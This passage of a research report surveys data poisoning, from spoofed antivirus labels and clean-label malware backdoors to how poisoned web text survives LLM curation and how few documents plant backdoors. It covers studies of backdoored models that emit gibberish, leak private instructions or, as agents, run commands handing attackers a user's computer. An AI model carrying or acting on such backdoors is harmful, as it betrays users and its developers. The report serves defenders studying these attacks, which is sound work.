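Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%, because the engines' changes mostly cancelled out. The most popular threshold in the literature was therefore among the worst. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to spot brief reversals, and see little benefit in following individual engines for months. Waiting did help with new malware. In two batches of 60 newly disguised ransomware files, the engines detected more after about three months than on the first day.

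A stable label can still be wrong. To measure accuracy, the team compared the ransomware with harmless programs it had built itself. Thresholds of 2 to 15 engines worked well for ordinary harmless programs, but much less well for those whose code the team had obfuscated (made hard to read). Legitimate companies obfuscate their software to protect it from copying, yet about three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the obfuscated programs. A researcher who wanted 95% of the files labelled malicious to be truly malicious would have needed a threshold of 45 to 55 engines, and would have missed about half the ransomware. The tests used few files and no malware other than ransomware, so the exact figures may not apply to other kinds.

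Obfuscation had much the same effect as label spoofing, although nobody intended it to deceive. Many engines treated the same harmless feature as a sign of malware, so their errors did not cancel out. Requiring more engines to flag a file before labelling it malware does not easily prevent spoofing. In two case studies, Lan and colleagues got 22 engines to flag a harmless app, which is above the range of thresholds that worked best for ordinary files.

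Choosing a short list of reputable engines did not solve the problem. The lists in the papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed followed no clear criterion and differed from one another. Several well-known engines, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, also flagged most of the obfuscated harmless programs as malicious. *Maat* advises researchers to recalculate the best threshold for each new set of scan reports. This takes time because VirusTotal does not rescan old files on its own and limits how many requests academic users can make.

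### Engines that vote together

Thresholds work because independent engines are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each engine wrongly flags one harmless file in 20. Three independent engines would all wrongly flag the same file only once in 8,000. If the three products run the same engine, they all wrongly flag the same files, still one in 20, so requiring three detections adds no protection.

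Zhu and colleagues measured how often this assumption fails. For each pair of engines, they compared the sequence of daily verdicts on each file, including when verdicts changed. They found that 16 of the 65 engines fell into five groups whose members behaved almost identically. The largest group had six members: GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. Any two of them gave nearly identical sequences on about 98% of the files. Another group consisted of Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products.

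An error shared by the largest group would therefore meet a threshold of five by itself, and one shared by the Microsoft group would meet a threshold of four. Joyce and colleagues tried to prevent this in EMBER2024 by requiring that the five products have no known relationship. That rule catches cases such as ZoneAlarm, which used Kaspersky's engine, or AVG and Avast, which merged in 2016. It may miss a group like Microsoft's, whose members belong to different companies, unless someone also compares how the products behave.

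The team also looked for engines that tended to change a verdict within a week of others making the same change. Four engines, including F-Secure and Comodo, followed many of the others. Zhu and colleagues caution that this does not prove copying, since several companies may be reacting at different speeds to the same outside list of threats. Either way, the late vote gives a researcher choosing labels no new evidence, and they suggest giving less weight to such "redundant votes".

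The groupings need regular checking. In a shorter test on 2,071 Android apps, five members of the largest group still voted together but ESET-NOD32 no longer voted with them, and the four engines that had followed others on Windows files tended to lead them instead. Companies have also changed suppliers and owners since the team collected its data from 2018 to 2020.

### Captions and quality scores

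Most pretraining text is not labelled as harmful or harmless, so attackers have no label to spoof. But developers rely on other people's judgements in two places.

Captions in image datasets such as LAION are also labels supplied by other parties. A file on VirusTotal gets dozens of verdicts, whereas a picture usually gets one caption, from the page that displays it. Anyone who publishes a picture before the dataset's maintainers collect it can also choose its caption. Captions are often easier to check than malware labels, because a person can see whether a caption fits the picture without specialist tools.

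People can check only a sample, though, and a sample would probably miss a small attack. If an attacker planted five bad examples among 33,000, as in the TikTok attack, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in seven chance of including any of them. Sampling can still estimate how noisy the captions are.

The other judgement is the quality score that a curation pipeline gives each page. Olmo 3's classifier, for example, gives higher scores to text that reads like a chatbot conversation. Because the score measures the form of the text and not its truth, an attacker who wrote false claims in that style should have a better chance of getting them into the training mix. This is an inference from how the classifier works, not an experimental result.

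Spoofing a quality score would do less harm than spoofing a malware verdict, because a false verdict gives the detector a wrong label for every app it applies to, while a high score only helps a page get into the training data. Averaging several quality classifiers would help if they had been trained on different examples. If they had all been trained on the same ones, they would favour the same pages and behave like one of the groups that Zhu and colleagues found. Developers who use a language model to label fine-tuning data face a similar problem, since one model's mistake can recur across thousands of examples.

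### Agreement among websites

The consensus rule for captions in the 2025 government guidance applies the idea of a detection threshold to web data, and a developer could also use it for factual claims in text. Like the threshold, it is appealing because a single hacked page or lying author could not satisfy it.

Agreement among websites is weaker evidence than agreement among antivirus engines, mainly because anyone can add more websites. VirusTotal works with a limited set of security companies, and an attacker can mislead their engines but cannot easily add ten of his own. On the web, he can register as many sites as he can afford, as the operator of the Pravda network did.

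Honest sites often copy each other too. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same news agency report, and dozens of sites may publish a company's press release without checking it. The evidence is still only one report or one press release. As with the engines that all recognised the same malware fragment, the number of sites that agree can mean little even when each acts in good faith. Counting owners instead of sites would not help here, because many owners rely on one source.

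A developer could instead adapt Zhu and colleagues' method by measuring which sites publish the same text at about the same time, then counting each group of such sites as one source. This is harder on the web than it was with their 65 engines, each of which judged nearly every file every day. A single Common Crawl release covers tens of millions of hosts, most of which share too few pages with any other host to compare, and a crawler may not record when a page first appeared. Sites that publish in different languages, as the Pravda network does, would also look unrelated unless the developer compared translations. A careful attacker could rewrite each copy so that the wording no longer matched.

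Standard curation would also have to change. Pipelines such as Olmo 3's delete duplicates early, which removes the record of how many sites carried a text. A developer who wanted to count sources would have to do so before deduplication and store the count with the surviving copy. This is feasible, since the pipeline already has to find the copies to delete them. But the count would cover only copied wording. Finding the same claim in different words requires another model to interpret the text, and that model will make its own errors.

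Agreement between sources also works best on well-covered subjects, where a developer needs it least because many independent accounts contradict false claims. On an obscure subject, in one of the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues described, every page a developer finds may come from the same campaign. A rule strict enough to exclude these pages would also exclude honest writing on subjects that few people cover, and a looser rule would let the campaign through.

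The number of sites that agree is a poor test for admitting pretraining text. It is more defensible for captions of common objects, because many unrelated photographers and shops publish pictures of them and an attacker would have to outnumber those publishers. Unusually close agreement may be more useful as a warning. If a hundred sites with no other history in the crawl begin carrying the same passage between one release and the next, the developer has good reason to have someone inspect them, and can exclude the whole group if they turn out to have a single source.

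## Screening content for poison

A file can come from a known source, carry the right label and still be poison. Severi and colleagues built such an attack against malware detectors. It is harder to screen for than label spoofing because a defender who re-examines each file finds nothing wrong. Comparing a file's label with its neighbours' labels, as Lan and colleagues did for spoofed apps, cannot help when every label is correct.

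### A pattern in correctly labelled files

The pattern is a combination of values for a few program features, such as size. The attacker sets these values in harmless programs and later in his malware.

Severi and colleagues chose the features using SHAP, a method that estimates how strongly each feature pushes a detector towards "malicious" or "harmless". An attacker wants influential features, and can give them either rare values or a combination of values that many real harmless programs already share. Rare values are easy for the detector to link to a label because few other files have the same values with a different label, but they make the poisoned files look odd. A common combination blends in but has less effect on what the detector learns.

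The main experiments used the original EMBER dataset, with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. In the easiest case for the attacker, who could set any feature, altering eight of the 2,351 features in 6,000 harmless programs (1% of the training set) made a decision-tree detector miss over 97% of the malware that was marked with the same alterations and that a clean detector had caught. The poisoned detector's accuracy on ordinary files barely changed.

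Changing a program too freely can break it, so the team wrote a tool that alters 17 features while keeping the program working. They made similarly cautious changes to PDF files and Android apps.

| Files | Number in dataset | Share of training set poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs (EMBER) | 600,000 for training | 1% | 56% to 83% |
| PDF files (Contagio) | 10,000 | 1.5% | 21% |
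| Android apps (Drebin) | 129,013 | 2% | 43% |

The Windows figures are for the decision-tree detector, and their range depends on how the attacker chose the values. To poison 1% of a vendor's 100 million training files, an attacker would need to get a million poisoned files into the set, which would be hard to hide from the source checks that Microsoft adopted.

### Three defences and what they missed

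The team tested three ways of finding the poisoned files among those labelled harmless. Clustering groups similar files and treats unusually tight groups as suspicious. Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, finds the main direction in which the files vary and discards the 15% that lie furthest along it. An isolation forest scores files by how easily a few random splits of the data separate each one from the rest, and discards those that are easiest to separate. The table gives the results for the decision-tree detector, with 6,000 poisoned files in the training set.

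| Pattern | Defence | Poisoned files removed | Other harmless files removed | Marked malware detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | None | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| Rare values | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 74% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 71% |
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99% |
| Common combination | None | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Common combination | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84% |
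| Common combination | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79% |
| Common combination | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |

The isolation forest removed every poisoned file with rare values and discarded about 4% of the harmless files. But it found only 3% of the poisoned files whose combination of values already occurred in ordinary software. The other two defences discarded far more harmless files and still missed most of the poisoned files with the common combination. Spectral signatures removed only 904 of the 6,000 poisoned files, yet the neural network's detection of malware with that combination rose from 85% to 97%. This result is hard to explain and unreliable.

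Even the good result depends on the team's guess that the attacker would use influential features. Because of that guess, the team searched only the 32 most important features. When it ran the isolation forest on all the features, it found about 1% of the poison.

### Later attacks and defences on malware

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found that the patterns that escape screening are not always weak. They poisoned 1% of the training data from two versions of EMBER, again using a decision-tree detector. The isolation forest found at least 99.7% of the poison when the attacker used the strongest rare-value methods, but less than 3% when the attacker used Severi and colleagues' common-combination method.

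That stealthy attack's success depended heavily on which harmless files carried the pattern. On the 2024 data, 7% of marked malware escaped detection when the attacker altered random harmless files, and 72% escaped when the altered files were the ones most like malware. A newer way of choosing the values let 99% escape, while the isolation forest caught only 10% of the poison. These experiments changed rows of numbers, not working programs, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

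A defender could compare suspicious files with a collection known to be clean. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz et al., 2024) argues that such a collection takes a lot of work to build in security, because experts have to analyse each file, and proposes a defence that doesn't need one. The defence groups the files labelled harmless by their 16 most important features and assumes that the largest group is clean. It trains a detector on that group and the malware, adds the groups that the detector fits best, and retrains. The detector should fit poisoned groups badly, so they should be left until last, and the defender can then discard them.

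On a 60,000-file sample of EMBER, rare-value attacks succeeded on 25% to 99% of marked malware, depending on the amount of poison. The best version of the defence cut this to 6–7%. For attacks using common combinations, it cut the success rate from 4–49% to below 2%. The resulting detector flagged about 2% of harmless files as malware, 20 times the strict 0.1% rate in Lan and colleagues' tests, although an undefended detector would also have raised some of those false alarms. Keeping the suspicious files but overwriting their important features reduced the false alarms, but sometimes let through more marked malware than no defence at all. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the method could spread the pattern over less important features, which would make the attack weaker but harder to find.

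An attacker can also narrow what the backdoor protects. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that hid a single malware sample while the detector went on catching the rest of its family, so a vendor who tests a new detector one family at a time would see nothing unusual. The attacker had to poison 4% of the training set in the best case and 7.5% on average, which the team estimates at a few million files. The team suggests that an attacker could reach that number by slipping the pattern into a popular code library, which honest developers would then build into their own software. Checking who uploaded each file would not help in that case, because the uploaders would be innocent.

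Another approach repairs the trained detector and leaves the data alone. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) identifies the neurons that a backdoor relies on and retrains the network so that those neurons lose their effect. Attack success fell from 100% to almost zero, even for a backdoor that protects only one malware family and had escaped earlier defences. The method applies to neural networks but not to decision trees. It also needs a set of vetted clean files equal to about 1% of the training set, or a million files for a vendor with 100 million.

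### Poison that website owners serve to crawlers

Some website owners now serve poisoned content to AI crawlers in protest against the use of their work for training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the output of such tools gets. Two of the tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. The third, Poison Fountain, returns plausible text and code with deliberate errors, and writes a new version for every request.

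The team searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for eight public addresses that Reddit users had described as serving generated content. The releases contained 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a trap built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so the count is weak evidence of how widely others use the tools. It is also tiny compared with the two billion pages in a single release.

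A page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a training set, so the team searched part of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls, and found one Nepenthes page. Its text uses English words but makes no sense, as in "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter was 98.5% confident that it was English.

### Why defective code and text pass the filters

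Poison Fountain is the more serious case because its output reads normally. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses and had three people examine 322 of them. They found errors in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One piece of code saved an empty value when there was data and tried to save the data when there was none. A news item named a baseball team that does not exist.

The team then ran the code through the published curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. The pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Among the examined files that passed, 65.2% had errors, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2's filters remove near-copies, machine-generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters or digits, but they don't check whether the code works. StarCoder2's training code comes from public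 repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% applies only if somebody uploads Poison Fountain's output to those repositories. Zhang and colleagues found a tool that already uploads it automatically.

For text, the result depended on the pipeline.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | Kept by C4's pipeline | Kept by DCLM-baseline's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
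| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's pipeline seems to have caught most of the poison, but it removed an even larger share of genuine documentation. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of its removals. The unfiltered pages did badly mainly because only 28% were in English.

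A trained quality classifier did no better than simple rules. The classifier in DCLM-baseline's pipeline rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Format also mattered for the crawler traps. When the team rebuilt the blogger's trap and varied only its punctuation, FineWeb's filters kept between 16% and 92% of the pages.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so its effect is unknown. The 564 documents share no trigger, unlike the 250 coordinated documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. The 564 are better evidence that filters miss errors than that protesters have damaged a model.

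### Running a program, testing code and checking a fact

A vendor can run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does, and ask an analyst about unclear cases. This works well against label spoofing, because a spoofed app does nothing harmful however many antivirus engines flag it. It does not work against the clean-label backdoor, because the poisoned files really are harmless. Severi and colleagues ran their altered harmless programs in a sandbox for up to two minutes each, and every one kept its harmless label. Two antivirus engines, ESET and Norton, also left every harmless label unchanged.

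In the sandbox, only 61% to 66% of the marked malware still behaved maliciously, because adding the pattern had broken the rest.

Program code in a training corpus allows some of the same checks. The simplest is whether the code follows the rules of its language, but 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code did. Another is whether the libraries it refers to exist. Only 3.0% of the poison referred to something the team could not find, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack, a large collection of genuine code. Filtering on this check would therefore discard a larger share of genuine code than of poison.

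Running tests on the code would catch errors such as the swapped instructions for saving data. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying what programs do, but they did not measure how much poison this would find. Many files cannot run without the rest of their project, and many have no tests. Passing a test shows only that the code does what the test checks, so code with a planted security flaw could still pass.

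Most factual text has no comparable test. A reader can look up a software version or a team's name, but many claims have no agreed reference, and checking even the easy ones takes time. The three people who examined Poison Fountain's output agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues then gave six language models the same instructions, and the best scored only 0.57 against the human labels. Three of the models put the share of defective documents close to the human figure but flagged different documents. They mostly missed errors that a reader notices only by following a whole document, such as broken logic.

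### Repeated strings and fluent text

A developer who cannot check whether a page is true can at least look for signs that someone mass-produced it. Near-duplicate removal, a standard curation step, cut the 179 pages captured from the blogger's trap to 55, because the trap reused a small stock of pages. But it removed only 16 of the 525 pages captured from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text each time.

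Searching for particular strings worked no better. None of the team's confirmed errors appeared more than once in the 2,000 Poison Fountain responses, so a search for one would find only the response it came from. The strings that did recur were ordinary, such as licence notices and the names of real functions. The team also tried flagging any name missing from a reference list of known code, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

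A backdoor gives the defender slightly more evidence, because its trigger has to recur. But a phrase that appears in 250 documents out of a billion is rarer than many slogans, proper names and standard sentences, so counting would expose it only if the phrase were odd or appeared in odd surroundings. Slanted passages without a trigger, such as those Graf and colleagues used to favour one aircraft maker, need not repeat any wording.

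Poisoned text that reads well also escapes filters for gibberish. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and some developers discard pages that score high. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so such a filter would have been more likely to discard FineWeb's text. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the pipelines, and the survival rates of poisoned and clean versions of the same documents differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. A perplexity filter caught some documents from one attack, which used a rare word as its trigger, but the published pipelines do not include such a filter.

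People also have trouble spotting poisoned text. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) studies poison in the document collections that chatbots search while answering, not in training data, but the task of spotting a planted document is much the same. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing judged 600 documents. They flagged 56.7% of the clumsily written poison from one earlier attack, 14.7% of fluent poison and 7.3% of the harmless documents. With 150 documents in each group, the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

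### What false alarms cost in a corpus of a billion documents

If a developer screens a billion documents with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones, they will discard about a million good documents. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the detector finds 90% of them, the developer will remove 225 and miss 25. Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents will be poisoned.

A developer who only wants to throw suspicious pages away can lose a million good documents with little harm, since 99.9% of the good text remains. But reviewing a million documents at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Vendors can send a suspicious file to an analyst because they have far fewer files that need review.

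Few detectors have shown an error rate as low as 0.1%, and those that have did so on other tasks. The checker in *PhantomLint* (2025), which looks for instructions to language models hidden in PDF files, raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference. All three were false, a rate of 0.092%, although three alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Detectors built for tasks closer to screening foundation model training data have done worse. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned pairs of images and captions. On clean data, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single-source datasets and 20% from a mixture of sources, which is closer to what a web crawl contains. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a detector for poisoned documents in search collections. Its best detection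 rates exceeded 90% for nearly all the models tested, and settings chosen to limit false alarms kept their rate below 10%.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) shows that a detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher on real web pages than on a benchmark. The study tested detectors of AI-written text, not poison, and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a standard benchmark. On web crawls used as a control, one detector, an open model from Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the study counted any AI text already in the control crawls as a false alarm.

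The next table applies these rates to a billion good documents. The results are rough, because each detector would behave differently on web text.

| What the detector looks for | False alarm rate | Good documents lost per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in PDF files | 0.092% | 0.9 million |
| AI-written pages, English only | 4.5% | 45 million |
| Poisoned documents in search collections | below 10% | up to 100 million |
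| Poisoned image and caption pairs | 5% to 20% | 50 to 200 million |
| AI-written pages, bilingual | 28.5% | 285 million |

Error rates that are manageable in a search system, which handles a few documents at a time, would overwhelm someone reviewing a training corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) estimates that one detector, set to a false alarm rate of 0.01%, would raise fewer than ten alerts a day, few enough for a person to read. The same rate would produce 100,000 false alarms on a billion documents. Another of its detectors, which looked for words typical of attacks, did well on general knowledge but poorly on a computer security forum, where honest users write those words all the time. A web corpus contains both kinds of text, so no single threshold will suit both.

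False alarms also tend to fall on unusual text. Two of the three hidden-instruction alarms came from passages with letters from non-English alphabets, and the bilingual pages had the highest false-alarm rate. A developer could set a more lenient threshold for small languages to avoid losing much of their text, but this would weaken the screening. In a corpus as small as Latgalian's, each poisoned page that gets through makes up a larger share of the text.

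## Estimating how much poison gets in and whether it is enough

Screening will miss some poison, so a developer needs to know how much is likely to reach the training corpus and how much it takes to change a model. Developers can estimate how much gets through their own pipeline with HalfLife, a method from Graf and colleagues. The best evidence on how much is enough comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every size of model they trained.

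### From a comment to a training corpus

HalfLife estimates the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a training corpus. It is the product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the step before it.

Graf and colleagues applied this to public comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid the risk of harming people who run or read live websites, they worked on stored copies. They replaced the real comments with test passages averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Olmo 3's extraction program and filters.

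| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The last three steps filter the pages, and 5.5% pass all three. The full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, which does not match their step-by-step figures.

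The filters score whole pages, so a good article helps the comment below it pass. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, which the team does not consider significantly different from 5.5%. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted comments using the filters' results as feedback, their survival rate did not improve significantly. Knowing the filters therefore seems to help an attacker little once the comment is on a page.

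### How many pages an attacker would need

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages. For 250 documents, that is 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. This assumes the attacker picks pages from the whole crawl, 96.6% of which have no comments. An attacker who skipped those would have to post on only about 6,300 pages.

Only 84,429 (23%) of the 372,883 pages with comments that Graf and colleagues classified by platform accepted posts without an account. Counting only those would cut the inclusion probability to about 0.03% and raise the number of crawled pages per attack to over 800,000. The attacker would still make 6,300 successful posts but would have to search longer for suitable pages.

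The estimate probably overstates how much poison an attacker could get in. Graf and colleagues detected comments in the stored code of each page, which doesn't show whether the site blocks automated posting. They tested posting only on their own copies of common blog software. On a real site, a poisoned comment would also have to get past any moderator and still be there when the crawler arrived.

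Graf and colleagues' result also depends on the single pipeline they used, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline kept very different shares of Poison Fountain's text. A developer should treat 0.13% as an example and measure the figure for their own pipeline.

Graf and colleagues compare their figure of 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, which is 0.067%. Comments are the larger route by that comparison, but an attacker would reach 0.13% only by posting on every page that takes comments, which would mean over 70 million pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release. One attacker might more realistically attempt a few thousand Wikipedia edits or a few thousand comments, and Wikipedia's volunteers are more likely to notice the edits than anyone is to notice the comments.

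HalfLife is mainly useful to defenders for showing which step is worth changing. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs could strip out comments or filter them separately from the article. Stripping comments would bring the probability of extraction by this route close to zero, which the developer could check by repeating the test. It would also remove honest discussion, which on some pages is more informative than the article. A milder option is to strip comments only from pages that accept posts without an account.

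### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements fail as a way to get poison into Common Crawl, though they look like an even easier route because anyone can pay to have their text shown on other people's pages. None of the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl contained a text advertisement. Nearly 93% were empty, because an advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

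The team then reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now held an advertisement, but usually inside a frame from another website, which text extraction cannot read. Only 5.6% of the advertising units contained readable text. In the cases the team inspected, this text was either the network's own topic links or stray program code, none of it written by the advertisers. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which website owners publish as ordinary text. According to DFRLab's audit, a press release paid for by a Chinese state broadcaster reached Meta's training data, so buying space on a page can still get text into a training set.

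Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned pages, Graf and colleagues planted four types of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had a model paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted text | What the team looked for afterwards | Share of documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
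| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Answers to harmful requests, with a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

A rewriting model is meant to preserve a page's meaning, so it removes odd strings and keeps false claims. Even where it removed the trigger from the harmful answers, it kept the harmful content 70% of the time. Rewriting should therefore protect better against crude backdoors than against propaganda. The protection disappears if the developer also trains on the original pages, and rewriting billions of documents is expensive.

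### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained each combination three times.

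The team tested each model by giving it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what it wrote next. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the backdoor failed in all of them.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack's success had depended on this share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as thoroughly as the smallest.

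This undermines the common reassurance that a large corpus dilutes poison. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus may even help the attacker, because it draws on more pages he could alter while the number he needs stays the same. They suggest that this number stays the same because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no examples that contradict the poison.

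The team then tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Adding the poison a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining also made no difference.

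In that last test, the models needed about four entirely poisoned batches, or roughly 4,000 examples. This is far more than 250, partly because each poisoned example has less effect when many arrive at once. So the number needed varies with the behaviour and the way the model is trained, even if it hardly varies with corpus size.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to succeed more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

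*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action in an agent, a model that can run commands. This behaviour is more harmful than the one in the earlier work, but success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

### What the 250 documents leave open

The pretraining experiments used a behaviour that is easy to learn and does little damage. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The largest commercial models probably have many times more than 13 billion parameters.

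*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a harder behaviour, in which a backdoor made an agent run a command that would let an attacker take over the user's computer. The team pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents using clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent gave the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a task.

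The table shows how often this happened in the largest model as the team reduced the poison. The trigger in these runs was a rare string planted in material that the agent read.

| Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned documents (approximate) | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the odd order of the last two is probably chance. Even so, 2,500 documents, ten times the number that made models write gibberish, had very little effect on this behaviour. Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results do not show whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as a corpus grows, but they do show that it can be much higher than 250.

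Hu and colleagues also tried a trigger that would occur naturally in a user's request. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts given to the 4-billion-parameter model. The agents almost never gave the command when the trigger was absent, so ordinary use would not have revealed the backdoor.

It is also unclear whether a defender should count documents or tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the test comments in the HalfLife experiments had about 50. If the total number of tokens matters, matching 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 included comments, and an attacker would have to post over 200,000 comments instead of 6,300. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that someone who could get one page into a corpus could make that page longer.

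Combining the two studies also mixes two types of poison. The 5.5% survival rate applies to fluent questions and answers, while the 250-document threshold applies to gibberish, and a filter might treat the two quite differently. The 190,000 pages are therefore a rough guide to the scale of an attack. A developer would need to measure survival and effect for the same poison to get a firmer number.

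### Whether later training removes the poison

A backdoor planted in pretraining threatens users only if it survives fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that taught the model to answer German questions in English reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. But the team knew what the backdoor did and chose the examples accordingly, which a developer facing an unknown attack could not do.

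Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested a more realistic sequence. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. Models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. All but the smallest revealed their private instructions when prompted with another trigger. Models were also still biased towards the products and false facts that the poison favoured, even without a trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make models answer harmful requests, failed because the models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers even before fine-tuning.

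The gibberish backdoor survived with 0.001% of the data poisoned. Since these models trained on 100 billion tokens, that is about a million poisoned tokens, or around 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. At a tenth of that amount, about 60 documents, the attack was no longer clearly effective. The two teams' thresholds are therefore much closer than they appear in different units.

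Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened planted preferences more in larger models. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, pretraining raised the rate at which a model favoured the attacker's chosen company by 18.6 percentage points in their smallest model (65 million parameters) and by 19.0 points in their largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest, though chance could explain much of the 2.6.

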